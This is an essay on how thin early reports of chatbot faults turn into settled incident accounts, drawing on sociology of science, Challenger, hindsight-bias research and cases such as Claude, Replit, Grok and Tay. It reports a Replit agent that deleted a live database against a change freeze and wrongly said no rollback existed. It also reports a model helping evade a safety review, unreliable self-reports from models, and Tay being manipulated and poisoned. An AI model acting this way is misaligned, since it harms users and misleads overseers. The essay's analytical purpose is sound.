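# How early ambiguous reports of model misbehavior become settled incident narratives

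## How does an odd report about a chatbot become an accepted account?

In AI safety, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system is alleged to have played a part in harm or near harm. When the system is a chatbot, the first evidence is usually thin, such as a few complaints, a screenshot or a tester's doubt. Such evidence is a *weak signal*, an early sign of a fault that could also appear if there were no fault. Within days or weeks, one explanation tends to replace the others and become the *accepted account*, which later writers repeat without argument or qualification. Companies, regulators and researchers then draw lessons from that account, so it matters whether the evidence ever supported it.

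An invented case shows the usual stages. On a Monday evening, a user of Juniper, an imaginary chatbot, posts on a forum: "Asked it to fix my cover letter. It told me it was tired of being corrected. Anyone else?" A screenshot shows only that one sentence from Juniper. Two people reply that the same thing happened to them, although one of them had only received a curt answer. This is the stage of notice, which depends a good deal on luck because most people who get a strange answer just ask again.

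On Tuesday, a company employee finds the thread. Her job is *triage*, which means deciding which reports to investigate, act on or set aside. She sends Juniper the same request ten times, gets ten polite answers and closes the ticket. Her decision is defensible, but her test was weak. If the odd sentence appears in one out of a thousand answers, ten tries will miss it 99% of the time. With a million such requests a day, about a thousand people would still see it daily.

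The screenshot gets public attention on Wednesday, when someone with a large following reposts it under the words "Juniper has started to resent its users". People who had never seen the problem now try to provoke it, and some succeed. On Friday, the company gives its official explanation: "Our early assessment is that last week's update may have made some replies more emotional. We have rolled it back while we look further." A *rollback* withdraws an update and restores an earlier version. "Early assessment", "may have" and "some" are *hedges*, wording that marks a claim as uncertain. The company may or may not follow up with a *post-mortem*, a published explanation of what went wrong and why.

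A month later, a newspaper column mentions "Juniper, which an update turned against its users". A year later, the same line appears on a conference slide. Neither writer has any evidence beyond Friday's statement. The complaints stopped after the rollback, which seems to confirm the account, but they might have stopped anyway once people lost interest.

### Where one strange sentence could come from

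The update was only one possible cause. A chatbot seems like a single system to users, but it is made of parts that different teams build and change at different times.

The chatbot is built on a pretrained model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. It normally picks each next piece of text with some randomness, and the novels and forums it learned from include many tired people. Juniper's sentence could have come from chance alone, with no underlying change.

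After its initial learning from text, a model goes through *post-training*, which shapes how it answers and behaves. One common form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which people compare answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. A score used in training to make some kinds of answer more likely is a *reward signal*, and developers can combine several. Post-training does much to shape the chatbot's *persona*, the character it presents, including its name, tone and apparent attitudes. It can also produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when doing so is inaccurate or bad for them. If the people who rated Juniper's answers liked a little emotion, the training may have made the chatbot too emotional. An *A/B test*, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results, could easily miss this,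 because a rare failure barely changes the average.

The *system prompt* contains standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. A new line telling Juniper to "talk like a frank colleague" might be enough to make it sound weary. Many chatbots also fetch web pages or files while they answer, and Juniper might have copied the phrase from a recruiter's blog. Finally, a fault in the serving software, which sends each request to a machine and returns the result, might have cut off the first half of an answer that read "An employer may think you are tired of being corrected".

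Each possible cause needs a different check. Engineers could rerun the request on the old model with the new prompt, then on the new model with the old prompt. They could also look up which pages Juniper had fetched, or see whether the bad answers came from one group of servers. Nearly all of this requires access that only the company has. Outsiders have cropped screenshots and Juniper's output when asked to explain itself, and neither is good evidence about causes. If the release changed the model and the prompt together, a successful rollback does not show which change caused the bad answers.

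Faults in the serving layer are easy to overlook and can produce complaints that sound like a change in the model. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic acknowledged in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it could not easily tell the first reports from normal variation in feedback. When the complaints became more frequent and persistent, it opened an investigation late in the month and found three separate bugs in its infrastructure. The bugs sent requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system select poorer responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. One bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September and affected a small percentage of requests to one model, according to the status notice that Willison (2025) quoted in *Anthropic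 status*. Anthropic also denied a rival explanation, that it lowers quality when demand is high.

### How the qualifiers fall away

Sociologists of science have described in detail how a doubtful claim comes to be stated as fact. The philosopher Bruno Latour spent two years among hormone researchers at the Salk Institute in California, and wrote up what he saw with the sociologist Steve Woolgar. In one scene, a scientist shouted from his office to ask whether any clinical group had reported a certain hormone in tumour cells. A colleague had read this in conference abstracts, where it appeared as a well-known fact, but when asked for the evidence was not sure that anyone had tested it directly.

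*Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979) sorts the sentences that scientists write and speak into five types, based on the presence of *modalities*. A modality is a statement about another statement, such as who made it, how good the evidence is, or how far others agree. A hedge is a modality that weakens the original statement. The Juniper story fits this scheme fairly well.

| Type | What marks it, in Latour and Woolgar | The same claim about Juniper |
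|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conjecture, common in private talk and at the ends of papers | "Maybe they changed something last week?" |
| 2 | A claim whose wording draws attention to the evidence, or the lack of it | "The update may have done this, but we have only a few examples." |
| 3 | An assertion inside a remark about its source or standing | "The company reported that an update made Juniper hostile." |
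| 4 | The bare assertion, as in a textbook | "An update made Juniper hostile." |
| 5 | An assumption so familiar that nobody states it | "How do we prevent another Juniper?" |

A writer can turn a type 3 statement into a type 4 statement just by deleting the attribution. "The structure of the hormone was reported to be X" becomes "the structure of the hormone is X," which is a different claim, even if no one has run a new experiment.

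Repetition helps an odd report gain acceptance. Latour and Woolgar saw researchers dismiss a single peak on a chromatograph, an instrument that separates substances, as noise. When the same peak appeared again under conditions the researchers regarded as independent, they were more inclined to say that a substance was there. A second and third screenshot of Juniper influence readers in much the same way. But by Wednesday most people posting screenshots had read the first complaint and gone looking for more examples, so their reports were not independent of it.

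Latour and Woolgar also followed one of the laboratory's papers through the literature. Between 1974 and 1977 it drew 62 citations. In 31 of them, later papers used its conclusion as a fact in their introductions. Four papers brought new data that confirmed the result, and one raised doubts about a measurement. For every paper that checked the finding, about six took it as given. This is one paper from one field. Its conclusion may well have been true, and dropping a hedge is a mistake only if nothing since then has justified it.

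The scheme has acknowledged limits. A reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that somebody made it, or strengthen it by showing that it has support, and readers can tell which only from the context. A statement can also move back towards conjecture, as when a referee calls a conclusion "premature". Most claims never become facts, but linger until people stop discussing them.

The Claude case includes a small example of how ambiguity drops out of an account. Anthropic's post-mortem describes the early complaints as hard to distinguish from normal variation, which leaves open that some of them were normal variation. A few lines later, it attributes the problems users reported to "infrastructure bugs alone". "Alone" is meant to rule out deliberate throttling, but read literally, it covers every complaint. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance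 Issues* (2025) went a little further, saying that what had looked like normal variation "turned out to be" three bugs. The bugs were real, but the story no longer includes the possibility that some complaints reflected only normal variation.

### Why insiders let signals pass

Latour and Woolgar help explain the end of the process. The best-known study of the beginning, when somebody sees a sign of trouble and decides it can wait, is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts, after the O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets failed. NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol had seen damage to these rings on earlier flights and had kept flying. Vaughan found in the archives that engineers had examined the damage each time and had always found a reason to call it acceptable. She named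 this process the normalization of deviance.

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, distinguishes three conditions in which a sign of danger fails to alarm anyone.

A *mixed* signal is a warning sign followed by good news. Engineers would find damage on a returning booster, trace it to something like a piece of lint on a ring, and fix that. After several flights without trouble, they concluded that they had understood the problem.

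A *weak* signal, in Vaughan's sense, is one that is hard to decipher or seems so improbable that nobody expects it again. In January 1985, a shuttle returned with the worst O-ring damage up to then, after three nights on the launch pad at 19 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit. Cold was a suspected cause, but so were many other factors, and such a cold spell in Florida seemed unlikely to recur. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly recalled "no scramble to get temperature data".

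A *routine* signal occurs so often that it becomes reassuring. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight. The engineers had predicted this because a new procedure for seating the rings made erosion more likely. They also believed a second ring would hold if the first failed. Each new case therefore seemed to confirm that they knew how the joint worked.

Vaughan uses "weak signal" in a narrower sense than usual. In the usual sense, all three kinds of signal were weak, because each was consistent with a safe joint at the time. Juniper's company could encounter all three: a complaint followed by two weeks without another, a bizarre answer that nobody can reproduce, and a steady trickle of complaints about tone that the support team has learned to expect.

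Vaughan's study is also useful because *Challenger* had an accepted account. The presidential commission and the press had left the public believing that NASA managers, warned of the risk, gave in to schedule pressure and broke safety rules to launch. Vaughan started from similar assumptions but changed her mind after studying the records. The Thiokol engineers who objected on the evening before the launch had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged rings. Some engineers had favoured the launch, but the commission called only those who had opposed it to testify. The managers had followed every launch rule. She concluded that the disaster "was a mistake, not misconduct".

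That verdict is a scholar's interpretation, and the pressure was real. Vaughan herself describes angry managers intimidating engineers during the final teleconference. Her evidence is strongest on the smaller points that can be checked against documents, such as who had recommended what and when, and these had dropped out of the popular story. The pattern recurred in 2003. A few days after the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, as Vaughan recounts in *System Effects*, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam like the one that had struck the craft and discounted it as a probable cause. Foam had come loose for years without disaster, but this time it was the cause.

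### What knowing the ending does to judgment

Vaughan attributes much of the gap between outsiders and insiders to hindsight. Psychologists use the term *hindsight bias* for the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Baruch Fischhoff measured it in 1975 in three experiments on students in Israel, and a medical journal reprinted the paper in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*.

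In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students then estimated the probability of each of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of them read a false one.

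English-speaking students who read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. False endings also raised the estimates. The probability of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed that ending. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and six versions of the experiment, and the probability rose in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Very few students thought the reported ending had been certain.

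The ending also changed which details students thought mattered. On a seven-point scale of importance, they rated the remark that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 4.28 on average when given no ending, 5.78 when told the British won and 4.11 when told the Gurkhas won.

Asking people to disregard the ending did not significantly reduce the original shift of 10.8 points. In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it, and the shift was still 9.2 points. In the third, students had to guess the answers of other students who knew no ending, and the shift was 8.7 points.

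Fischhoff acknowledged, against his own reading, that news of an outcome can be real information, so a person who learns that the Gurkhas won may be right to rate their chances higher. Nobody can compute the correct probability of a unique event, so the experiments cannot show how much of the shift is error. They do show that people fail to recover their own earlier view, or other people's, even when asked to.

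The size of the effect remains uncertain, though its direction seems better established. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding a substantial average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; pooling all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The third attempt also failed, but its summary is worded almost exactly like that of Seda and colleagues, so the two failures may share a sample.

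### First and second stories

In medicine, Richard Cook and David Woods connected hindsight to the explanations people settle for. *A Tale of Two Stories* (1998) calls the account that follows a notorious accident the *first story*. It is short, names one cause, usually human error, and blames whoever was closest to the harm. The investigation ends once a culprit is found. The *second story* comes from slower research and identifies several factors, each necessary for the accident but sufficient only in combination.

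Cook and Woods's standard example of a first story is a Florida surgeon who amputated the wrong leg. Public attention fixed on the surgeon, and the state revoked his licence. Cook and Woods saw a more general hazard in the symmetry of the body. Hospitals know that it invites errors and have defences against them, but in this case all the defences had failed at once. The public record was too thin to show why. They add in a note that reports later linked the same surgeon to an operation on the wrong patient. They suspected a deeper story there as well, but a reader could fairly conclude that the individual mattered too.

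A second story did emerge for gallbladder surgery. When surgeons began to operate through small incisions with a video camera, injuries to the bile duct became more frequent and more severe. Inexperience was the obvious explanation, and the statistics partly supported it, but it left out most of what a later study found. Dominguez and colleagues showed a video of a difficult operation to 20 surgeons and trainees and recorded their comments as they watched. The hard part was deciding, with a poor view of the anatomy, when to give up on the camera and open the patient. Better visual aids and training could help with that decision, and so could hospitals that did not treat opening the patient as a failure.

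The first explanation for Juniper is "a bad update". A second might combine the update with a new line in the system prompt, an A/B test that measured only averages, and a ticket closed after ten tries. An explanation with more causes is not necessarily more accurate, since software sometimes fails because of one wrong line.

### What the cases can test

These ideas come from laboratories, spaceflight and medicine, and it is an open question whether they hold for chatbots. However, their predictions can be tested against documents.

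If Latour and Woolgar's description applies here, writers will drop the hedges as they repeat one another's accounts, without any new evidence. A case in which the hedges survive, or disappear only after someone has properly checked the account, counts against their description. Vaughan's work implies that people inside the company had often seen the problem early and recorded reasons for letting it pass that were sensible at the time. Messages showing that they recognised the danger and hid it would point to misconduct instead.

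Fischhoff's results suggest that later writers will describe the first reports as clearer warnings than they seemed at the time, and will pick out the details that fit the ending. His false endings raise the possibility that a wrong explanation could reshape the memory of a case just as a right one could, though he tested beliefs about outcomes, not causes. Cook and Woods's work suggests that the first public explanation will blame one person or thing near the end of the chain of events, such as a user, an employee or a line of instructions, and that any thorough inquiry will find other conditions that the failure needed.

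All of this could fail to hold for chatbots, because they differ from the original settings. NASA's engineers could take apart a returned booster and inspect its O-rings, and nobody disputed that *Challenger* was lost. With a chatbot, it may be unclear whether the event even happened, the company can change the system within hours, and the best evidence is in logs that outsiders never see.

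## Why are first reports so hard to interpret?

A chatbot's answers vary by chance, a screenshot shows only part of a conversation, the company may change the system before anyone can repeat the test, and people copy one another's reports. Any of these can make an early complaint hard to interpret, even when everybody involved is honest and careful.

### Rare faults and small tests

Ten tries were too few to catch Juniper's odd sentence, and even 1,000 can be too few for a rarer fault. If a fault appears in one out of every 10,000 conversations, the chance that it appears in none of 1,000 test conversations is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. With ten million public conversations a day, it would appear about 1,000 times a day.

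A clean test still limits how common the fault can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a fault, a rate of up to about 3/n is still possible at 95% confidence.

| Clean test conversations | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Highest rate still possible (3/n) | Daily cases at that rate, out of ten million |
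|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Tests are often not a fair sample of real use. According to Anthropic, one of the three bugs behind the Claude complaints of August 2025 initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, rising to 16% in the worst hour. The routing was "sticky", so users who reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server, while others noticed nothing and said so. Another bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A/B tests had also missed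 GPT-4o's sycophancy a few months earlier.

### What a screenshot leaves out

A chatbot's answer depends on its whole input, including the system prompt and everything earlier in the conversation. A screenshot usually shows only the last exchange, so readers may not see that the user had asked for a villain's monologue ten messages earlier.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's behaviour can depend on text outside the visible chat. The researchers built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in AI models, then edits the prompt and reruns it to find the cause. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. The investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold", which no screenshot of the chat would have shown.

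Small details of a request can also affect whether an error appears. Google's model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code would do in 26 out of 30 runs. After the system renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 out of 30. Someone who retyped the request from memory could easily have failed to reproduce the error and decided that the complaint was false.

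Screenshots can also be faked, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before capturing it. In May 2024, Google began showing AI-written summaries above search results for everyone in the United States. According to Quartz, the answers that went viral included advice to put glue on pizza, to eat one rock a day and, for a depressed user, to jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Google's *AI Overviews* acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" but added that "a very large number of faked screenshots" had circulated with them. Some fakes were obviously silly, while others made it look as if Google had given dangerous advice. Google had an obvious interest in pointing to fakes, and it didn't say what share of the screenshots were fake. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* nevertheless reported that Google "says most of the shared screenshots are fake". Leaked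 documents can be hard to authenticate too, as the dispute over Sydney's leaked system prompt showed.

### The system changes before the test

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, and reversed this on 7 April. A bug introduced on 26 March and fixed on 10 April made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for an hour. From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt included an instruction to keep answers short. When Anthropic published this explanation in late April, an outsider testing the current version would have found none of the three faults.

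The company's own staff also had trouble, because neither their daily use of the tool nor their evaluations reproduced the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the reasoning bug from testers. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found a 3% drop on one evaluation only when they removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations.

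The programmer Simon Willison (2026) commented that users' complaints that the model had got worse turned out to be "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves were not to blame. Complaints also sometimes disappear. For example, a Microsoft forum that matters to the Sydney case has disappeared.

### How much a second report adds

Bayes' rule gives a rough way to weigh early reports. Suppose a company has found that 5% of odd reports point to a systematic fault. This is the *prior*, and as odds it is 1 to 19. Suppose also that a new report is four times as likely to appear if there is a fault as if there is none. This is the *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying the odds by it gives 4 to 19, or a probability of 4/23, about 17%. A second independent report of the same quality makes the odds 16 to 19, or about 46%, and a third raises the probability to about 77%.

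These inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. Still, the calculation shows why a single report deserves some attention but not much belief. It also shows why a small test that doesn't find the fault should provide little reassurance. If the suspected fault occurs in one out of 10,000 conversations, 1,000 test conversations without it multiply the odds by 0.9, which lowers the probability from 17% to 16%.

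The jump to 46% depends on the second report being independent. A repost of the first screenshot would appear whether or not there was a fault, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 17%. More often, nobody knows which reports are copies. Suppose a viral post like the one about Juniper has a 90% chance of prompting a copycat complaint, whether or not there is a fault, and an independent complaint has a 40% chance of appearing if there is a fault and a 10% chance if there isn't, the same ratio of four. The chance of seeing at least one more complaint is then 94% with a fault and 91% without. The likelihood ratio is only 1.03, so the new complaint raises the probability from 17.4% to 17.9%.

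News coverage multiplies in the same way. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) also ran in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard and the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, with the same opening sentences. A search would turn up several articles on three continents that all rest on one agency's reporting. A copy is more useful if the person making it checks something, for instance by rerunning the full prompt and publishing the result.

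### Asking the chatbot what went wrong

People who can't see the logs may ask the system what happened, but its answer can be wrong. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, despite instructions to freeze all changes. A press report archived by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, quotes his posts about the aftermath. According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible and the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) wrote that he suspected the agent had either invented its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature as covering "any database changes".

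The agent's messages also gave a motive, that it had "panicked". SFist (2025) took this from PCMag, which had taken it from Lemkin's screenshots, and SFist's headline stated the panic as fact. The archived report referred more cautiously to "what appear to be Replit messages". Lemkin could test the agent's statement about the rollback by trying one, but nobody could test its claim of panic that way. A model trained on human writing could produce "I panicked" without anything like panic having occurred, because that is what a person in a story would say after wrecking a database. Replit's remedy didn't depend on the agent's motive, since the company, according to Fortune, separated development databases from live ones and improved its rollback system.

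On 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Rizwan (2025), in *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?*, collected the explanations that Grok posted afterwards. Some replies attributed the suspension to Grok's statements that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Another cited answers that people had seen as antisemitic, one in French cited statistics on homicide and race, and one in Portuguese suggested bugs or mass reports. Grok also called a screenshot of the suspension "a fake", though the suspension was real. Musk called the episode a "dumb error" and said that Grok did not know why it had been suspended.

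That is plausible, because a chatbot has no record of an administrator's decision unless somebody supplies one. The press had few other sources. AFP reported that there was no official explanation, while Gizmodo wrote that X had cited "inappropriate posts". The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* quoted Grok's statement that the reason "remains unclear", then summarized what "Grok itself claimed" in deleted posts. The chatbot had become a source on its own earlier output. The Associated Press had also used a chatbot as a source in February 2023, when it reported, in a passage that Willison quoted, that Microsoft had declined further comment but "Bing itself agreed to comment".

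### What the introspection experiments found

Grok's suspension happened outside the model, but a model might still have some access to its own workings. Researchers have been testing this since at least 2024. In a technique called *concept injection*, they record the pattern of internal activity that a word produces in a model, add that pattern during an unrelated conversation, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word in only about 20% of trials at the best setting, but had no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also warned that other details in the answers, such as how the thought felt, might be made up.

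In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 words. Detection peaked at 53.9% in Qwen and 31.7% in Llama, but correct naming peaked at only 13.9% and 12.9%. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time. The models could apparently detect that something was odd without identifying it, and gave a stock answer instead.

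Even the detection may be less specific than it looks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as internal tampering too. Results also depend on the set-up. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the processing of one sentence out of nine and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. It answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer and 37.7% when they made it a few layers later, against 11.1% for guessing. A simple classifier could find traces of the disturbance even in an untrained network, so success at this task need not mean that a model can inspect itself more broadly. *A mechanistic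 study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable. It found that the internal changes caused the reports and argued that the model processes information about its own state before answering.

Someone investigating an incident needs to find out why the model gave a particular answer, not just detect the misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether models can report this themselves. They planted hints in prompts, such as a user's opinion or, in quiz questions, a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer B, and asked each model whether removing the hint would change its answer. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not it was true. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost never did, and when a hint had changed its answer, it answered yes 0% of the time for user opinions and 19% for quiz hints. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 32% and 62% of the same cases from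 the transcript alone. Training improved the models' answers about themselves, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no sign of inside knowledge.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about models' explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to decide cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain each decision. Other models then predicted the decisions in similar cases, with and without the explanation. The explanations improved predictions by 11% to 37% of the maximum possible, and they helped more than explanations written by other models. But 5% to 15% of them led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures.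 When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A stated rule can often capture the kinds of decisions used in this study, but a strange answer from a deployed chatbot is probably closer to the cases that Karvonen and colleagues studied, where an incidental phrase may be the cause.

A model's confession is no more reliable than its denial. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits, including inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. An insightful tone doesn't make a model's account more reliable either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models guessed authors' ages and then explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, often using some form of the word "stereotype", but had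 the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six.

A model's explanation can still suggest something to test. An investigator can run the request 30 times with the supposed cause in the prompt and 30 times without it, then compare the results. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at one or two dollars. But the test requires the complete prompt and an unchanged version of the system, and a member of the public with a screenshot usually has neither.

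## Were users to blame for what Tay and Copilot said?

Microsoft blamed users for deliberately provoking its chatbots when Tay misbehaved in March 2016 and when Copilot did in February 2024. The company had access to the systems that outsiders lacked. Many users had tried to provoke the chatbots, but provocation explains some of the answers much better than others.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016, on Twitter and two messaging apps. Tay imitated an American woman aged 18 to 24 and used technology from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with millions of users in China. According to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

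Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on 4chan, a message board known for pranks and abuse, began at 11:00. For almost six hours, its members goaded Tay more or less at random. At about 16:50, a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat any text that followed "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. By evening, Tay had praised Hitler and insulted feminists, Jews and black people. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

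Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. The company first said that "as it learns", some of Tay's responses were inappropriate and reflected how people were talking to it. It then blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). On 25 March, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised, took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time", and attributed the posts to a coordinated attack that had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Learning from abuse, misuse of a feature and a security hole are different faults, but the BBC, in *Tay*, took the apology to mean that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature".

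Tay came back on 30 March and got stuck in a loop. *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (Meyer, 2016) reported that the bot sent itself and several other accounts the message "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, in front of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft soon withdrew Tay again.

### Where the offensive posts came from

Users dictated some of Tay's posts with the "repeat after me" command. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were produced this way. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer wrote that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that the cause of such posts was "almost always dictation". Users then shared a screenshot of only the last step, which hid the command. But Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which he called non-random, so readers can't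 check the proportion.

Some posts were not dictated by users, or at least nobody has shown that they were. Examples appear in the early press coverage, Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), the Wikipedia article *Tay AI Chatbot*, and Ethics Unwrapped's teaching case *A.I. & Trust* (2025).

| What Tay posted | What the user had done | Explanations that fit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white supremacist slogan | Asked Tay to repeat it | The "repeat after me" command | Neff and Nagy |
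| Comments about Hitler | Sent Tay pictures | Stock phrases in the picture feature | Neff and Nagy |
| "Jews did 9/11" | Wrote that this seemed likely | Learning that day, simple echoing, or a command that the account leaves out | Ethics Unwrapped |
| "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism" | Asked whether Gervais, a comedian, was an atheist | Original training data, or learning that day | The Verge |
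| "It was made up" | Asked whether the Holocaust had happened | Original training data, or learning that day | *Tay AI Chatbot* |
| A crude remark about Taylor Swift | Teased Tay for dodging a question about pop singers | Original training data, or learning that day | MIT Technology Review |

Smerity argued in *TayAndYou* that Tay was "toxic before human contact" because Microsoft had trained it on toxic tweets, whereas the popular explanation is that it learned from the people abusing it. One reply that people had found witty duplicated a tweet from a month earlier, and Smerity wrote that many of the most noticed replies were near-copies of older tweets. Tay might therefore not have learned anything from its conversations that day. This fits Neff and Nagy's description of a system that stored past conversations and ranked possible replies from them. Such a system could insult someone on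 its first morning without users teaching it to. However, Smerity gave few examples, and old material in some replies doesn't rule out learning in others.

Thomas first wrote that phrases users dictated to Tay had entered its language system and resurfaced in later conversations. Later that day, he added a note saying that he had searched for such cases, found none, and now thought the claim was wrong. He guessed that "repeat after me" was a developers' command that ordinary software testing should have caught, but warned that he had no access to Tay's code.

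Offensive text reached the public because filters were missing, whether or not users had dictated it. The AI expert Azeem Azhar suggested that Tay should have refused to respond to words such as "Holocaust" or "genocide", which would have stopped both kinds of post. Tay did have some filters. It gave almost identical answers about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. Thomas read these as the output of a fixed rule, but Abby Ohlheiser of The Washington Post suspected that staff had begun editing Tay's replies.

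Microsoft could have settled most of this but never did. PCWorld noted at the time that Lee's apology didn't explain how the vulnerability worked. The company has not published Tay's logs or training data, or said whether "repeat after me" was a built-in feature. In a passage quoted in O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, Lee wrote that Microsoft had expected more interaction to make the AI "get better and better". That could mean that Tay updated itself by the minute or that engineers planned to retrain it later. Only Microsoft had both the launch version and the evening version of Tay. Asking both versions the question about Gervais would have helped separate old training data from new learning.

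### How the story got shorter

Some coverage on the second day was fairly careful. The Verge warned that the matter was "not quite as straightforward" as the screenshots suggested, and said only that some of the abuse "seems" to be "sinking in". Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, described the "repeat after me" command as one part of the problem, separate from learning.

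Three days later, Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) presented Tay's learning as fact. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) did the same. It mentioned the command but added that Tay had "internalized" some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its evidence was the Gervais reply, which The Verge had used more cautiously in 2016.

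Reference works then repeated the claim. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on Tay that PromptRiskDB reproduces. The entry attributes the unprompted posts to Tay's "internalization of this detestable language", wording close to IEEE Spectrum's. An older catalogue hosted by Hack Liberty also treats the case as an attack on training data and lists Lee's apology as its only source. A Canadian textbook, eCampusOntario's *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, uses Tay as an example of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from.

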